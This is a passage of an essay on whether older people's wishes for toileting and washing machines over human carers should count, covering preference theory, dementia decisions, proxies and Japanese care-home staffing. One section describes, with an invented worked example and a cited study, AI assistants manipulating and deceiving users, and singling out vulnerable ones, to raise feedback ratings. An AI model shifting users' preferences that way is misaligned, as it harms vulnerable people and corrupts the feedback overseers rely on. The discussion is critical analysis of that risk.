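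If the home offers all four options, Ruth chooses the familiar carer, by 8 to 6 over the next best. The machine alone, her choice from the shorter list, is now third. She would have given the same scores all along if anyone had asked, so her preference for the machine depended on which other options were offered. Birgit chooses the machine alone from either list, because she would rather wash in private however kind her carer is.

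Before she had a regular carer, Clara would have chosen the machine alone, even if offered every option. After a month with a carer, she prefers the carer to the machine. Under a test Elster proposes, if people completely reverse their ranking of two things when their options change, this suggests that the old ranking was not fully their own. Clara's reversal fits this pattern, but she may simply have learned what a good carer is like. To find out, one would have to see what happens if the carer leaves. Clara has learned something if she misses the carer, but her preferences are following her options if she soon decides again that carers are no use.

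That experiment would be unkind, because Clara was fairly content with her machine at 7, and if the home gives her a regular carer and then takes the carer away, she may be less happy than before. Elster discusses the same problem on a larger scale when he asks whether the Industrial Revolution was bad if it raised people's wants faster than their incomes. He thinks some frustration can be worth having when it comes with wants that are really one's own, and he objects to solving social problems by "issuing vast doses of tranquillisers". A home that kept Clara from meeting a good carer so that she would stay content with her machine would be doing something similar.

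Ruth's position is much like that of the Japanese respondents who said that human hands would really be better, but that they would feel reticent with a person. About the same share of respondents gave this answer in each of Orix Living's surveys from 2012 to 2015. The company did not ask them about a human carer with whom they would feel no reticence.

The familiar carer might not be a relative. Among people who did not want their husband or wife to care for them, 35.3 per cent said someone else would be better. Among those who would go into a care home if dementia made them forget the person closest to them, 23.6 per cent said it was easier to let outsiders care for them. For these people, the familiar carer in the full range of options would be a nurse they had got to know.

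The German survey suggests that a choice between a machine and whoever happens to be on shift leaves out what nearly everyone considers good care. Hajek and colleagues found that 99.3 per cent of respondents thought it important for carers to be kind and understanding, 92.5 per cent wanted a small team, and 91.5 per cent wanted carers to have enough time. These figures probably overstate how strongly people feel, since it is easy to agree that carers should be kind.

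### Giving a preference less weight

The fourth step would be for others to give the woman's preference less weight. Economists and philosophers who base ethics on people's preferences have long accepted that some preferences should count for less, and have proposed ways to filter them.

The economist John Harsanyi held that the ultimate test of what is good for a person is her own preferences, provided they are her true ones. *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* distinguishes manifest preferences, which show in behaviour, from true preferences, which a person would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a good state of mind for choosing. If a resident wants the machine because she wrongly thinks the staff find her revolting, her preference rests on a mistake, and somebody should tell her so. She may then change her mind, but if she still wants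 the machine, this distinction gives no reason to discount her wish.

Harsanyi also excludes antisocial preferences, such as those based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice, even if they would pass that filter, because goodwill towards one person cannot oblige us to help him hurt another. This exclusion applies to the resident who wants to keep Turkish nurses away from her because she despises them, but not to a woman who wants to wash alone because she is ashamed of her own body, since her wish is not directed against anyone.

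Goodin (1995), in *Laundering preferences*, asks how governments should add up what citizens want. Some wants are so nasty that people invoke rights to block them. Goodin thinks we should first see whether we can "launder" the preferences, and that there is more to a person's wants than a simple ranking. For instance, people have preferences about their preferences, so a smoker may want a cigarette and wish he didn't. If a resident wishes she could accept help, a carer can encourage her without imposing anyone else's values. But if she is content with her wish for privacy, this kind of laundering does not change it.

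Goodin also points out that a government can insult people by taking a degrading preference into account, even if it never acts on it. Similarly, a care home would insult its staff if it recorded "dislikes foreigners" in its planning system as a taste like "likes tea with milk", even if it changed no shifts. This is another reason to treat prejudice differently from shame.

None of these filters supports discounting a preference simply because it has an unjust cause. A man whose house has been burgled may want a stronger lock, which he would not want if nobody had wronged him. Fitting the lock does not make the burglary acceptable, and refusing to fit it would not remedy the burglary. Similarly, a woman made ashamed by years of jokes about incontinence may want a toilet that cleans her without a carer, and it is not wrong to give her one even though the jokes were wrong.

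Refusing her could add a second injury. Stigma has already made her feel disgusting, and now she would have to let carers see and touch her every day because other people disapprove of how she came to feel that way. She would bear the whole burden of correcting an attitude she did nothing to create. She might also be told that her wish is not really her own, which would hurt someone who already doubts whether she counts as an adult. There is no good reason to expect that making her accept help would cure her, and it might only confirm that her wishes do not matter.

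If a preference for a machine should count for less because it comes from low self-regard, then so should some people's acceptance of human care. Stigma can teach an old man that he has no right to be particular, so he puts up with any helper he is sent, even a careless one. Someone who raises this doubt only about requests for machines is probably objecting to the machines themselves.

Still, giving a woman a toilet that cleans her does not deal with her contempt for herself. A carer who notices that contempt has reason to keep talking to her, take an interest in her and show no disgust at her body, all of which they can do while she keeps the toilet. Her preference can count fully in deciding who cleans her, but much less in deciding whether she needs company.

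### Effects on people who do not use the machine

Giving one person a machine may be harmless, even if giving everybody one would not be. If machines took over most toileting and washing, fewer people would ever help an older person in the bathroom. Sons, daughters and young care workers would have less chance to learn that changing a pad is an ordinary job. Incontinence might seem more shameful because it was so hidden, and people who still needed human help would stand out more. Ulusoy and Schablon's interviewees thought that some residents were hostile to foreigners because they had grown up without meeting any. Lack of contact with dependence might have a similar effect.

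A machine that everybody uses may carry less stigma than one that a municipality delivers after an assessment, such as the wash toilet that Anna's brother in Denmark saw as a sign of dependence on the state. Hearing aids, reading glasses and stairlifts all compensate for something the body no longer does well, and few people now think less of someone for wearing glasses. In many Japanese homes, people who can wipe themselves use a wash-and-dry toilet seat, so an older person who comes to depend on one has nothing new to explain to visitors.

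The studies of machines in use in Denmark, Sweden and Japan do not show which effect is stronger. They recorded what users and staff thought of the machines, but not what relatives, neighbours or the general public thought of people who need intimate care. Anna's account of her family is one of the few pieces of evidence about these attitudes, and it comes from a single person. Counting machines would not settle the question, since stigma could rise or fall as their number grew.

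A researcher could measure the effect by asking people the same questions about incontinence and dependence over several years, in places that adopted the machines early and places that adopted them late. Danish municipalities would suit the study because they already have many wash-and-dry toilets. The study would need to include people who still rely on carers for washing, and ask them whether others had begun to treat them differently.

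Even if such a study found that the machines deepened the stigma, that would be a poor reason to refuse one to a particular woman. A toilet in her private bathroom hardly affects what the public thinks about old age. The municipality that buys thousands of them and writes the brochures has far more influence, and it could start by describing the toilet as a convenience rather than a rescue from disgrace.

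## What a care system should do with the preferences it is given

When someone asks for a machine instead of a carer, a care home or municipality has to decide how to respond. Artificial intelligence researchers study a similar problem called alignment, or making a system act in accordance with what people want or value. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) divides the problem into a technical part, how to make a machine reliably pursue a given aim, and a normative part, which aim it should pursue. A wash-and-dry seat raises almost no technical problem, because it does the same thing whenever someone presses the button. But the normative question applies to the whole care system, including the staff, rules, devices and any software that together determine how a person gets washed.

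### Four targets

A care system could aim to follow a person's present requests, satisfy the preferences she would have if she were well informed, promote her wellbeing, or meet the standards of a good carer.

What a resident asks for now is the easiest preference to establish, and nobody knows better than she does whether a carer's presence embarrasses her. But Gabriel worries that people sometimes want things that harm them or others, and that their preferences may have adapted to their circumstances.

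A care system that aimed at an older person's informed preferences, which resemble Harsanyi's true preferences, would correct for her mistakes about the facts. But somebody has to guess what she would want if she knew more, and the guess may reflect what the guesser wants for her. More information doesn't settle every case either. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that people's values can change through drift, choice or a new way of life, and that the later preferences need not be better informed than the earlier ones.

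Wellbeing includes health, safety, relationships, autonomy and a sense of self-worth. Gabriel thinks people broadly agree on these core elements, but adds that something can be in a person's interest without anyone being entitled to do it. A shower might be good for a man's skin, but carers would need a much better reason than that to force him to take one.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour the last of the four targets. They argue that an AI system should meet the standards that suit its role, and that people's preferences are evidence it needs to do this, rather than the target itself. Their description of a good assistant would mostly fit a good carer too. Such an assistant doesn't presume to know what someone wants, helps with hard choices without pretending to know the answer, lets the person's values develop without manipulating them, and respects other people.

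In many cases the four targets recommend the same thing:

| Situation | Present request | Informed preference | Wellbeing | A good carer would |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She likes privacy, can work the seat and has plenty of company | Machine | Machine | Machine | Provide the machine |
| She wrongly thinks the staff find her disgusting | Machine | Perhaps a carer | Either | Tell her the truth, and provide the machine if she still wants it |
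| She wants machines for everything and has no visitors | Machine | Hard to know | Machine, with more company | Provide the machine and offer company at other times |
| She won't let anyone change a soiled pad | No change | Probably a change | A change soon | Find out why, offer another way and come back shortly |

The carer's standards are the best target for a care system because they take the other targets into account. A system that follows them does what the older person asks by default, but it also has reason to inform her in case she is misinformed, and to offer more than she asked for out of concern for her wellbeing. The weakness of this target is that somebody has to write the standards, and a manager writing them alone might define a good carer as one who finishes on time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected to negotiate the standards, which in a care home would have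 to include the residents.

### Systems that change what people want

Whichever target a care system adopts, it may change the preferences it is supposed to serve. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe the problem mathematically. They write θ for a person's state of mind, including her beliefs, emotions and tastes, and let it change over time, partly because of what the AI system does. If R(θ) is the rating she gives in that state of mind, a program that developers train to maximise her satisfaction as she goes along is maximising the sum

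R(θ₀) + R(θ₁) + R(θ₂) + …

The program can increase this sum by giving her what she wants, or by changing θ so that she gives higher ratings.

Suppose an AI assistant schedules a woman's daily wash and asks her to rate each one out of 10. The numbers are invented:

| | Original rating | Rating after the remark |
|---|---|---|
| Wash by a carer | 7 | 3 |
| Wash by a machine | 5 | 8 |

If the assistant says nothing and books a carer every day, it collects 7 points a day. Instead, it remarks on the first morning that carers notice things and sometimes talk. A carer still washes the woman that day, but the remark has made her self-conscious and she rates the wash at 3. From then on she is relieved to have the machine and rates it at 8. After *n* days the silent assistant has 7*n* points, and the other has 3 + 8(*n* − 1), or 8*n* − 5. Their totals are equal on the fifth day, and by the thirtieth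 the assistant that made the remark leads by 235 to 210. By the woman's original ratings, her month with that assistant was worth only 152.

A program can change people's preferences without anyone intending it to. Carroll and colleagues consider a simple class of cases in which a change of mind is permanent. They prove that, in these cases, if the average rating after the change can exceed the best average without it, a program that maximises these ratings over a long enough period will bring the change about. A program that developers reward for use would have an even simpler incentive to change preferences, since every wash by a carer would count as a loss.

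If the assistant planned only a day ahead, it would not make this remark, because it would lose four points on the first day. But it might also cancel the carer whenever the woman felt awkward, even though each cancellation could make the next visit harder.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count, and find problems with all of them. Using her first preferences can lock her into them, and using her final ones leaves the system free to shape them. The most cautious rule allows an action only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences she might come to have, which in many cases leaves doing nothing as the only option. But doing nothing isn't neutral in intimate care, because somebody still has to wash her, and the existing rota will have shaped what she thinks of carers.

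Language models have learned this kind of behaviour in simulations. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) found that models trained to get good feedback from simulated users reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify those users and behave properly with everyone else. In a care home, average satisfaction scores would not reveal the manipulation, and a resident who is ashamed of her body may well be one of the vulnerable users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that training on human feedback may reward models for manipulating users.

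*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls this gradual shaping of users' wishes "preference laundering". This is almost the opposite of Goodin's laundering, because the system hides its own aims in what people appear to want.

The toileting machines in the Japanese and Danish trials can't do any of this, because they neither learn nor talk. But a manager with a target for machine use has the same incentive as the assistant. If staff answer the bell more slowly once a resident has a sealing toilet, she will use it more, and the records will make this look like a growing preference. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) makes the general point that repeated choice may reflect what someone already wanted, the effect of earlier exposure, or both. Records of use are therefore poor evidence of what residents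 want.

People may be satisfied with a machine and still lose something by using it. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) argue that developers who train chatbots on users' immediate satisfaction miss slower effects. They cite research suggesting that long use of conversational AI can make human relationships feel like too much effort and contribute to withdrawal from other people. They also report benefits, including relief from social anxiety. This research is about chatbots. A toilet doesn't converse with its user, so it is less likely to make people impatient with carers, but a bathing machine that chatted might.

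Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, reply to Carroll and colleagues that influence is unavoidable and not always bad, so designers should limit it rather than try to eliminate it. One limit they propose is that people should endorse how things went when they look back. This is a useful check, but the case of the woman in the example would pass it, since by the end she is glad to be rid of carers. Kanwal and Tran therefore also need their separate limits on manipulation and false beliefs. The simplest protection is to avoid rewarding programs or managers for how often residents choose the machine.

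### One resident, task by task

Doris, an invented resident, is 84 and has just moved into a care home after a stroke. Her mind is clear, but her left arm is weak, and she can stand only while holding a rail. On the admission form, under personal care, someone has written "prefers machine". The home has wash-and-dry seats, sealing toilets and an automatic shower cabin, none of which uses AI. Staff want to find out more, but that is no reason to make her wait, so they show her how to use the seat and the toilet that same evening.

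Over the next few days, a carer called Paula goes through each task with Doris. She asks what Doris would like and, if Doris doesn't mind saying, why.

| Task | First answer | Reason | Choice after three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toilet at night | Machine | Doesn't like calling the staff | Sealing toilet |
| Cleaning after the toilet | Machine | Has always hated the idea of anyone wiping her | Wash-and-dry seat |
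| Undressing | Machine | Thought there was one | A carer |
| Showering | Machine | Home-care workers rushed her | Paula, or the cabin on Paula's days off |
| Hair washing | A person | Enjoys it | A person |

The admission form turned out to be right about two tasks out of five.

Paula has to be careful how she asks. Kanwal and Tran review decades of research showing that people often form their preferences while answering, so the wording and order of the questions affect the result. Asking "Would you rather keep your dignity with the seat?" makes it uncomfortable to say no. It is safer to ask Doris how her last few showers went, which gives her a chance to mention the rushing without suggesting it to her.

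Paula then tells Doris about all the options for a shower, including one Doris had not thought of, which is to have the same carer each time with forty minutes set aside. This has to be a real offer. In the German survey by Hajek and colleagues, 98.2 per cent of respondents wanted a professional carer to be punctual and reliable, nearly as many as wanted kindness. If Paula is constantly called away, Doris will be choosing between a cabin and a carer she can't rely on.

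Next, Doris tries Paula and the cabin for two weeks each, because people can't always tell in advance how an arrangement will suit them. *Getting to grips with the process of decision-making in long-term care* describes Annie, an 83-year-old who chose a care home on her friends' recommendation. Its old-fashioned look and atmosphere soon irritated her, and it seemed to her like a prison. The trial of Paula matters as much as the trial of the cabin, since Doris has never had an unhurried carer. She may stop either trial at any time.

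Staff also note how often Doris eats in the dining room and talks to other people, starting before the trial so that they can compare. In the sixth week she stops coming to breakfast. She may be staying close to her toilet, like the Japanese man who withdrew to his room, so staff ask her what has changed. She says she is afraid of having an accident. They give her a table near the dining-room toilet, and she comes back on most days. If she had said she was tired of the company at breakfast, that would have been a valid reason too. In *Promoting resident thriving in nursing homes*, a staff member described residents who are very content on their own, so it makes sense to compare Doris with her earlier self rather than with the most sociable resident.

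Paula sets a date in the care plan to ask Doris again in three months. She will ask sooner if Doris falls ill or loses someone close to her. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* found that when frail older people changed their preferences, it was usually because of a new awareness of their health, and that life events could also change preferences. Both good and bad experiences of care tended to keep preferences stable. A preference may therefore stay the same only because of one bad experience with a carer.

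Finally, Doris can change her mind without a meeting or a waiting list. She can tell any member of staff, or put a card in a box, and she doesn't have to give a reason. Privacy matters because she might not want to hurt Paula's feelings by asking for the cabin, or look foolish by giving up a machine she asked for.

All this takes staff time, which many homes lack. But most of it is conversation that carers could have while doing other things. The home would otherwise have spent the time showering Doris in a way she did not want, or maintaining a cabin for someone who preferred Paula.

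### What a talking assistant may say about shame

An AI assistant could ask some of Paula's questions. Doris might find it easier to admit certain things to a machine, as people did in the interviews with a virtual human. But the assistant would also be well placed to exploit what she told it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from them. This suggests testing anything an assistant says about shame by asking whether it would still persuade Doris if she knew who gained from it. For example, "The seat will never judge you" would sound less kind if she knew that the home saves an hour of staff time when she uses it.

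If Doris says she is ashamed to need help, the assistant may tell her that many people feel this way and that she can have a carer she knows, the seat, or a mixture. It may correct a factual mistake if it has good grounds. If she says the staff must find her disgusting, it shouldn't agree just to please her, or invent a reassuring remark from Paula. It could offer to tell Paula that Doris is worried, and let Doris decide.

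It also shouldn't keep telling her that she has nothing to be ashamed of. *Position* (2026), which argues that developers should optimise language models for users' wellbeing, notes that heavy-handed guidance can make people resist it. The paper also argues against simply deferring to users, and it treats the balance as an unsolved practical problem. For shame, a reasonable rule is to respond when she raises it, say the helpful thing once, and never bring it up as a reason to choose one option, because that could teach her to find her body embarrassing when she hadn't before.

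*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) suggests that assistants could help people work out what they value, for example by asking someone who wants "healthy living" what part of health they care about. An assistant could similarly ask whether "privacy" means that nobody sees Doris or that nobody hurries her. But the paper also lists an open research question, which is how to tell reliably whether an AI agent is giving genuine moral help or subtly manipulating someone. Until researchers can do that, a home could have an independent person put the same questions to some residents. If many more of them choose the machine when the assistant asks than when the person does, they may be speaking more freely to the assistant, or it may be steering them, and the home would need to find out which.

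### Past wishes and present reactions in dementia

Suppose that four years later Doris has dementia. While she was well, she wrote that nobody should ever wipe her. Now the water jet makes her cry out, but she is calm when Paula washes her and hums.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, the usual view in medical ethics is to follow a written directive if there is one, otherwise to decide as the patient would have decided, and to fall back on her best interests only if nobody can tell what she would have decided. This order favours the seat. *Consent for others* explains the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's distinction between experiential interests, which concern how life feels at the time, and critical interests, which concern living by one's values. This distinction also favours the seat, because never being wiped by another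 person might have been part of Doris's idea of a dignified life, and on Dworkin's view that interest survives even if she no longer understands it.

*The problem of value change* disagrees, arguing that people with dementia can still value things and that what they value may change. Those deciding for them should therefore ask what they would want now if they could work it out and say so. This favours Paula in Doris's case.

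The UK's Nuffield Council on Bioethics, which Nordgren (2017) quotes in *How to respond to resistiveness towards assistive technologies among persons with dementia*, gives neither past nor present wishes automatic priority. It weighs how strong the wishes are, how important the decision is and how much distress it causes. In intimate care, these considerations usually favour the present reaction. A decision about life support may be made only once, whereas Doris would be frightened several times a day, and being wiped does not undo the life she led before. Her old wish should still decide what staff try first, and they could honour part of it by having only Paula wipe her.

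People with dementia may refuse care for reasons that include pain, hunger and not recognising the carer. *How do family carers and care-home staff manage refusals* notes that some researchers define such refusals as meaningful communication. In *How Can We Improve Personal Care Interactions to Reduce Care Refusals*, Backhouse, Killett and colleagues (2025) reviewed 71 sources and interviewed 15 people, including carers and one person with dementia. They concluded that people are more likely to accept personal care when they trust the carer and feel safe. Their recommendations include saying what comes next, offering simple choices, stopping when asked, and coming back later. Most of the evidence is of modest quality. The reviewers rated only six sources as highly rigorous, and only four focused on showering or bathing.

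A machine for intimate care can do very little of this by itself. A person has to notice when Doris stiffens, stop the water and work out what is wrong. If she refuses the seat but accepts Paula on several days, she is probably objecting to the seat. If she refuses both, staff should check for pain or a cold room before concluding anything about machines.

Nordgren thinks staff should by default accept a "no" from someone with dementia. They may eventually have to influence the person to wash or take medication, but they should be more reluctant to press assistive technology on anyone, because it is usually only a helpful extra. Doris needs to be clean but doesn't need a machine to clean her, so staff can accept her refusal of the seat at once and offer another way to wash. They should not treat it as a refusal to be washed. In *Autonomy conquers all*, a study of home nurses, resistance commonly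 led to less care, and one patient had gone months without a shower.

Nordgren lists eight ways to influence someone who refuses: tailored information, rephrasing, rational persuasion, nudging, incentives, appeals to a doctor's authority, deception and coercion. For robots, Nordgren rules out deception and probably coercion, because more human help is a better alternative. Nordgren treats rephrasing as free of pressure, but one of the examples is to say "This is just a test", which would be a lie if the robot were meant to stay.

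### Proxies who also pay

When Doris can no longer explain what she wants, staff may ask her son, who knows things they don't, such as that she always hated cold bathrooms. But *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults*, the plan for a trial with 240 pairs of older people and their chosen proxies, starts from the finding that most families can't accurately predict an older relative's preferences about future health care.

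He may also be paying for his mother's care. If a machine reduces the bill or spares him from coming to help, he gains from believing that she would have wanted it. People with dementia and their families recognise both the value of a relative's knowledge and the risk of self-interest. In *A Real Bucket of Worms*, Sarah, a 71-year-old with dementia, wanted her daughter or someone else who knew her "from the heart" to adjust outsiders' advice. Another participant, Chris, warned that a carer might have a "mercenary viewpoint" and arrange things to suit himself. Care homes and municipalities have the same conflict of interest when they speak for a resident, usually with more money at stake.

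It therefore makes sense to ask the son what his mother valued, but not to let him alone decide to replace her carer. Staff can ask him what she used to do and say about washing, which is easier to answer honestly than whether she would like the machine. They should record who gave each answer and whether that person would save money or time from the change. *The economics of decision-making in dementia care and related life-limiting illness* cites a review which found that decision-making by people with dementia ranges from autonomous to shared to "pseudo". Asking Doris for her opinion after the home has installed the machine and cancelled the carer would probably be pseudo decision-making.

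Staff also should not assume that someone who needs a proxy today will always need one. If they stopped asking Doris after one bad month, they could miss her recovery. Block and Roberts (2025), in *Transitions Between Self and Proxy Completion of Nursing Home Resident Care*, studied 357,321 American nursing home residents whose preferences staff had recorded twice in 2019. For 40,799 of them, a different person answered the second time. In 33.8 per cent of these cases, the resident took over from a relative or staff member, and nearly half of the residents who took over from a family member had dementia. The preferences reported also varied with who was answering.

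Staff can also ask too often. In *How is autonomy supported for people with dementia*, staff kept checking residents' preferences to avoid making assumptions, but the frequent questions tired some residents, and one relative said that an educated guess gave her mother peace of mind. On most mornings Paula can begin the way that worked yesterday and watch Doris's face to see whether it still suits her.

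### Informing a choice and overriding it

A care system should ask every resident the same questions, whether she prefers a machine or a carer. Someone who simply wants a machine may find the procedure patronising, since nobody asks a resident why she wants a carer or suggests that she try the shower cabin for a fortnight before deciding. If only the people who want machines have to explain themselves, the procedure makes machines harder to get, however gently staff apply it. A resident who puts up with carers because she doesn't know about the wash-and-dry seat also has as much to gain from a full list of options as Doris did.

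Whether a step is paternalistic also depends on what happens if the resident says no to it:

| Step | It informs her choice if | It overrides her choice if |
|---|---|---|
| Asking why | She can decline to answer | Staff withhold the machine until they like her reason |
| Trying human care | She can skip the trial or stop it | She must complete it to get the machine |
| Watching for withdrawal | Staff tell her what they have noticed and offer company | Staff take the machine away because she is alone more |
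| Asking again | One "no" settles it until the agreed date | Staff repeat the question until she gives in |
| Setting a default | She can switch the same day | Switching is slow or hard to find out about |

Even a question can put pressure on someone who depends on the questioner for her next bath. Paula can reduce the pressure by saying at the start that Doris will keep the seat whatever she answers. Some pressure will remain, which is another reason to let residents switch by putting a card in a box.

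*Positive Alignment* (2026) argues that AI systems should support human flourishing but let people and communities decide what flourishing means, because otherwise support can turn into paternalism. The same applies to a care home whose staff worry about a resident's isolation. They may invite her to lunch every day if she doesn't mind the invitations. Taking away her toilet to make her come out would impose their idea of a good life on her, and she might stay in her room anyway, without a toilet.

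Staff are sometimes right to override a resident's preference. If Doris, in advanced dementia, refuses all help and her skin begins to break down, staff may have to wash her against her wishes, as gently and briefly as they can. They may also refuse requests that wrong someone else, such as a request for a machine that films her roommate. But shame alone does not justify overriding a preference. If a clear-headed resident has heard the options and still wants to wash without a carer, her wish is reason enough to let her.

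## Whether machines replace care workers

When someone asks to be cleaned by a machine and her care home or municipality provides one, this usually frees some of a carer's time. A manager, rather than the person who asked for the machine, decides how to use that time. The carer might spend it talking to her or helping somebody else, or the manager might employ fewer carers.

### Substitution and use alongside carers

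Substitution means using a machine in place of human care hours rather than alongside them. Almost every care machine takes over part of a task, so telling the two apart requires comparing a person's total time with carers before and after the machine is introduced. If the machine takes over *m* minutes of a carer's daily work with her, and carers spend *r* of those minutes with her in some other way, she loses *m* − *r* minutes of human contact a day. The machine works fully alongside carers when *r* equals *m*, and substitution is complete when *r* is zero.

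A machine can replace some of a carer's time with one resident without reducing the home's total staff hours. For example, the carer may use the time saved to help another resident, which leaves the first with less human contact.

A shortage of workers makes it harder to tell whether machines are replacing them. According to *介護テクノロジーに係る施策の動向について*, a Japanese health ministry presentation from June 2026, prefectures estimated that the country would need about 2.4 million care workers in fiscal 2026, some 250,000 more than it had in 2022. A home may buy sealing toilets because nobody applied for a night post, in which case the toilets do not take a worker's job. But if the home copes for a year, its manager may remove the empty post from the budget, which would make the reduction in staff permanent.

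### From a preference to a saving

A preference for machines can be used to argue for cutting care, even if nobody says anything false. Suppose a municipality offers wash-and-dry toilet seats to everyone who gets help with toileting, and promises that visits will continue for anyone who wants them. Suppose 70 per cent accept the seat. Some of them would prefer help from a person, as about one in five of Orix Living's Japanese respondents did, but the 70 per cent figure does not distinguish them from the rest.

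A finance officer sees the 70 per cent acceptance and budgets for fewer visits the next year. The remaining carers have longer rounds, so people who kept their visits wait longer. Waiting half an hour on the toilet is miserable, so some of them ask for the seat too. Acceptance rises to 85 per cent, which seems to confirm the officer's decision, and the municipality cuts visits again. It still offers human help, but the help comes too late for anyone who needs it quickly.

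The totals do not show that the first group chose between a seat and a prompt visit from a care worker, while for people who switched later the alternative to a seat was a slow visit.

Japanese care homes do not seem to buy machines mainly because residents ask for them. In *介護ロボットの効果実証に関する調査研究事業*, a survey for the health ministry in fiscal 2018, 1,845 care providers reported on their equipment. Among those with monitoring devices, 64 per cent said a subsidy had prompted the purchase, 41 per cent cited the manager's judgement and 32 per cent a request from staff. The questionnaire did not list residents' requests as a possible reason. Only 26 per cent of these providers said they checked the resident's wishes when using the devices. The share was higher for toileting aids, at nine of twelve providers, but that sample is very small.

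### Forty-eight minutes a day

The following figures are also invented. Hilda lives in a care home, where a carer takes her to the toilet six times a day, for eight minutes each time. That gives her 48 minutes of human company a day, whether or not anyone planned it. She then gets a machine that lets her manage five of the visits alone.

| Arrangement | Times a carer comes | Minutes with a carer |
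|---|---|---|
| Before the machine | 6 | 48 |
| Machine takes five visits, nothing replaces them | 1 | 8 |
| Machine takes five visits, a carer comes for a 20-minute coffee | 2 | 28 |
| Machine takes five visits, carers give all the time back | 1, plus 40 minutes at other times | 48 |
| Machine halves every visit | 6 | 24 |

If nothing replaces the five visits, Hilda loses 40 minutes with carers each day, or about 243 hours a year. The manager sees an opportunity in this, because cutting the same visits for thirty residents like Hilda would free 20 hours of carers' time a day, equal to two and a half eight-hour shifts.

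Hilda might be glad to lose these minutes if she dreads the visits. But a carer may notice during a visit that her ankle has swollen, and the loss is greater if she sees few other people. If she also had 90 minutes a day of help with meals and dressing, her time with carers would fall from 138 minutes a day to 98. If she lived alone and the toilet visits were her only visits, it would fall from 48 minutes to 8.

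The last row of the table is closer to what many real machines do. For example, a bedside flush toilet in a Japanese nursing home halved a carer's time per visit. With a machine like this, Hilda would lose 24 minutes of a carer's time, but somebody would still see how she was six times a day.

Shortening a visit saves a home-care service less money than cancelling it, because the carer still has to travel. A municipality that has promised savings from wash-and-dry toilets therefore has a reason to cancel whole visits, and people living alone have the most to lose from cancellations.

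### Staffing in 857 nursing homes

The best evidence that machines do not displace care workers comes from Japan. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka, 2021) studied about 860 nursing homes that had answered a national survey in 2017. A revised version under the same title (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) uses the same data on 857 homes. About 26 per cent of the homes had at least one robot.

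Simply comparing homes with and without robots would be misleading, because a home may buy robots precisely because it cannot find staff. The researchers therefore used regional subsidies as what economists call an instrument:

- Prefectures planned to subsidise very different numbers of robots per nursing home, apparently for reasons unrelated to how many carers a particular home could hire.
- If homes in the more generous prefectures had both more robots and more staff, the robots probably caused the difference, provided that the subsidies did not affect staffing in some other way.

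The subsidies typically covered half the price of a robot, up to 100,000 yen (about 1,000 dollars). By this method, Eggleston and colleagues estimate that adopting robots increased the number of care workers by 28 per cent, nurses by 39 per cent and staff overall by about 26 per cent. All of the increase came from non-regular employees, who have flexible contracts, receive fewer benefits and often work part-time. The number of non-regular care workers roughly doubled, from an average of about twelve. Homes with robots were also 26 percentage points less likely to report difficulty keeping staff, a large effect given that about a third of all homes did.

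To check their method, the researchers compared labour markets in prefectures with and without subsidies and found them similar. They got much the same results using the previous year's subsidy plans. They also allowed for other local subsidies for recruiting staff, which might otherwise have explained the results.

Even so, the effect is surprisingly large. The average home employed 42 care workers, so a 28 per cent increase means about twelve more people, after the home bought equipment that was often just a bed sensor. The homes' revenue did not grow significantly, and it is unclear how they would have paid the extra workers. A simple comparison, without the subsidy method, found only 4 per cent more care workers in homes with robots, a difference that could be due to chance.

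Part-time work may explain much of the puzzle. The survey counted employees but did not record their hours. If two part-timers replace one full-time carer, the home has more employees but residents get the same amount of care. Eggleston and colleagues accept that full-time-equivalent staffing may not have changed, and they leave open whether hours of care per resident rose or fell. Their estimate for regular care workers is a fall of about 8 per cent, but the true figure could be anything from a fall of about a quarter to a rise of about a sixth. The study is good evidence against mass dismissals, but it cannot show that residents had as much time with carers as before.

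The 2021 version also found that robots reduced the monthly pay of regular nurses. The researchers suggest that monitoring devices let nurses work fewer night shifts. A nurse who hated nights would welcome this more than one who relied on the extra pay.

### Quality of care

The study does not directly measure the quality of care. Eggleston and colleagues infer from easier retention that "quality may be improved, or at least not damaged", and they see the higher number of nurses per resident as another hopeful sign. Both inferences are reasonable, since residents benefit from carers who stay, but having more nurses on the payroll may not mean more hours of nursing.

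The 2026 version adds findings from a later survey, covering 2020 to 2022, by some of the same researchers. Residents of homes with robots had fewer pressure ulcers, which can be a sign of neglect, and staff restrained them less often. The researchers point out that the link is only a correlation. A well-run home might buy robots and also turn its residents more often. Stanford APARC publicised the study with a headline that included "Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality", which is more definite than the evidence justifies.

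The study also included few machines for intimate care. The most common machines were monitoring devices, in 14.9 per cent of homes, and transfer aids, in 7.7 per cent. Only about four of the 857 homes (0.5 per cent) had a toileting aid, and about 25 (2.9 per cent) had a bathing aid. A sensor still needs a person to respond to it, but a sealing toilet may not need anyone, so it is easier to use in place of a care worker.

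The 2021 version describes an earlier government pilot in 40 nursing homes. Managers reported that with monitoring devices, one worker could sometimes give help that had previously required several, although the task took just as long. Residents may welcome having fewer people in the room, but the home could count this as a saving of staff.

### Subsidies, shortages and falling budgets

The homes in this study adopted robots under unusually favourable conditions. Public money from outside the wage budget paid for part of the equipment. Carers were hard to find, with about twice as many job offers per applicant as in the Japanese economy as a whole, so managers had good reason to keep their staff. The homes were all non-profit and nearly full, and they charged regulated prices.

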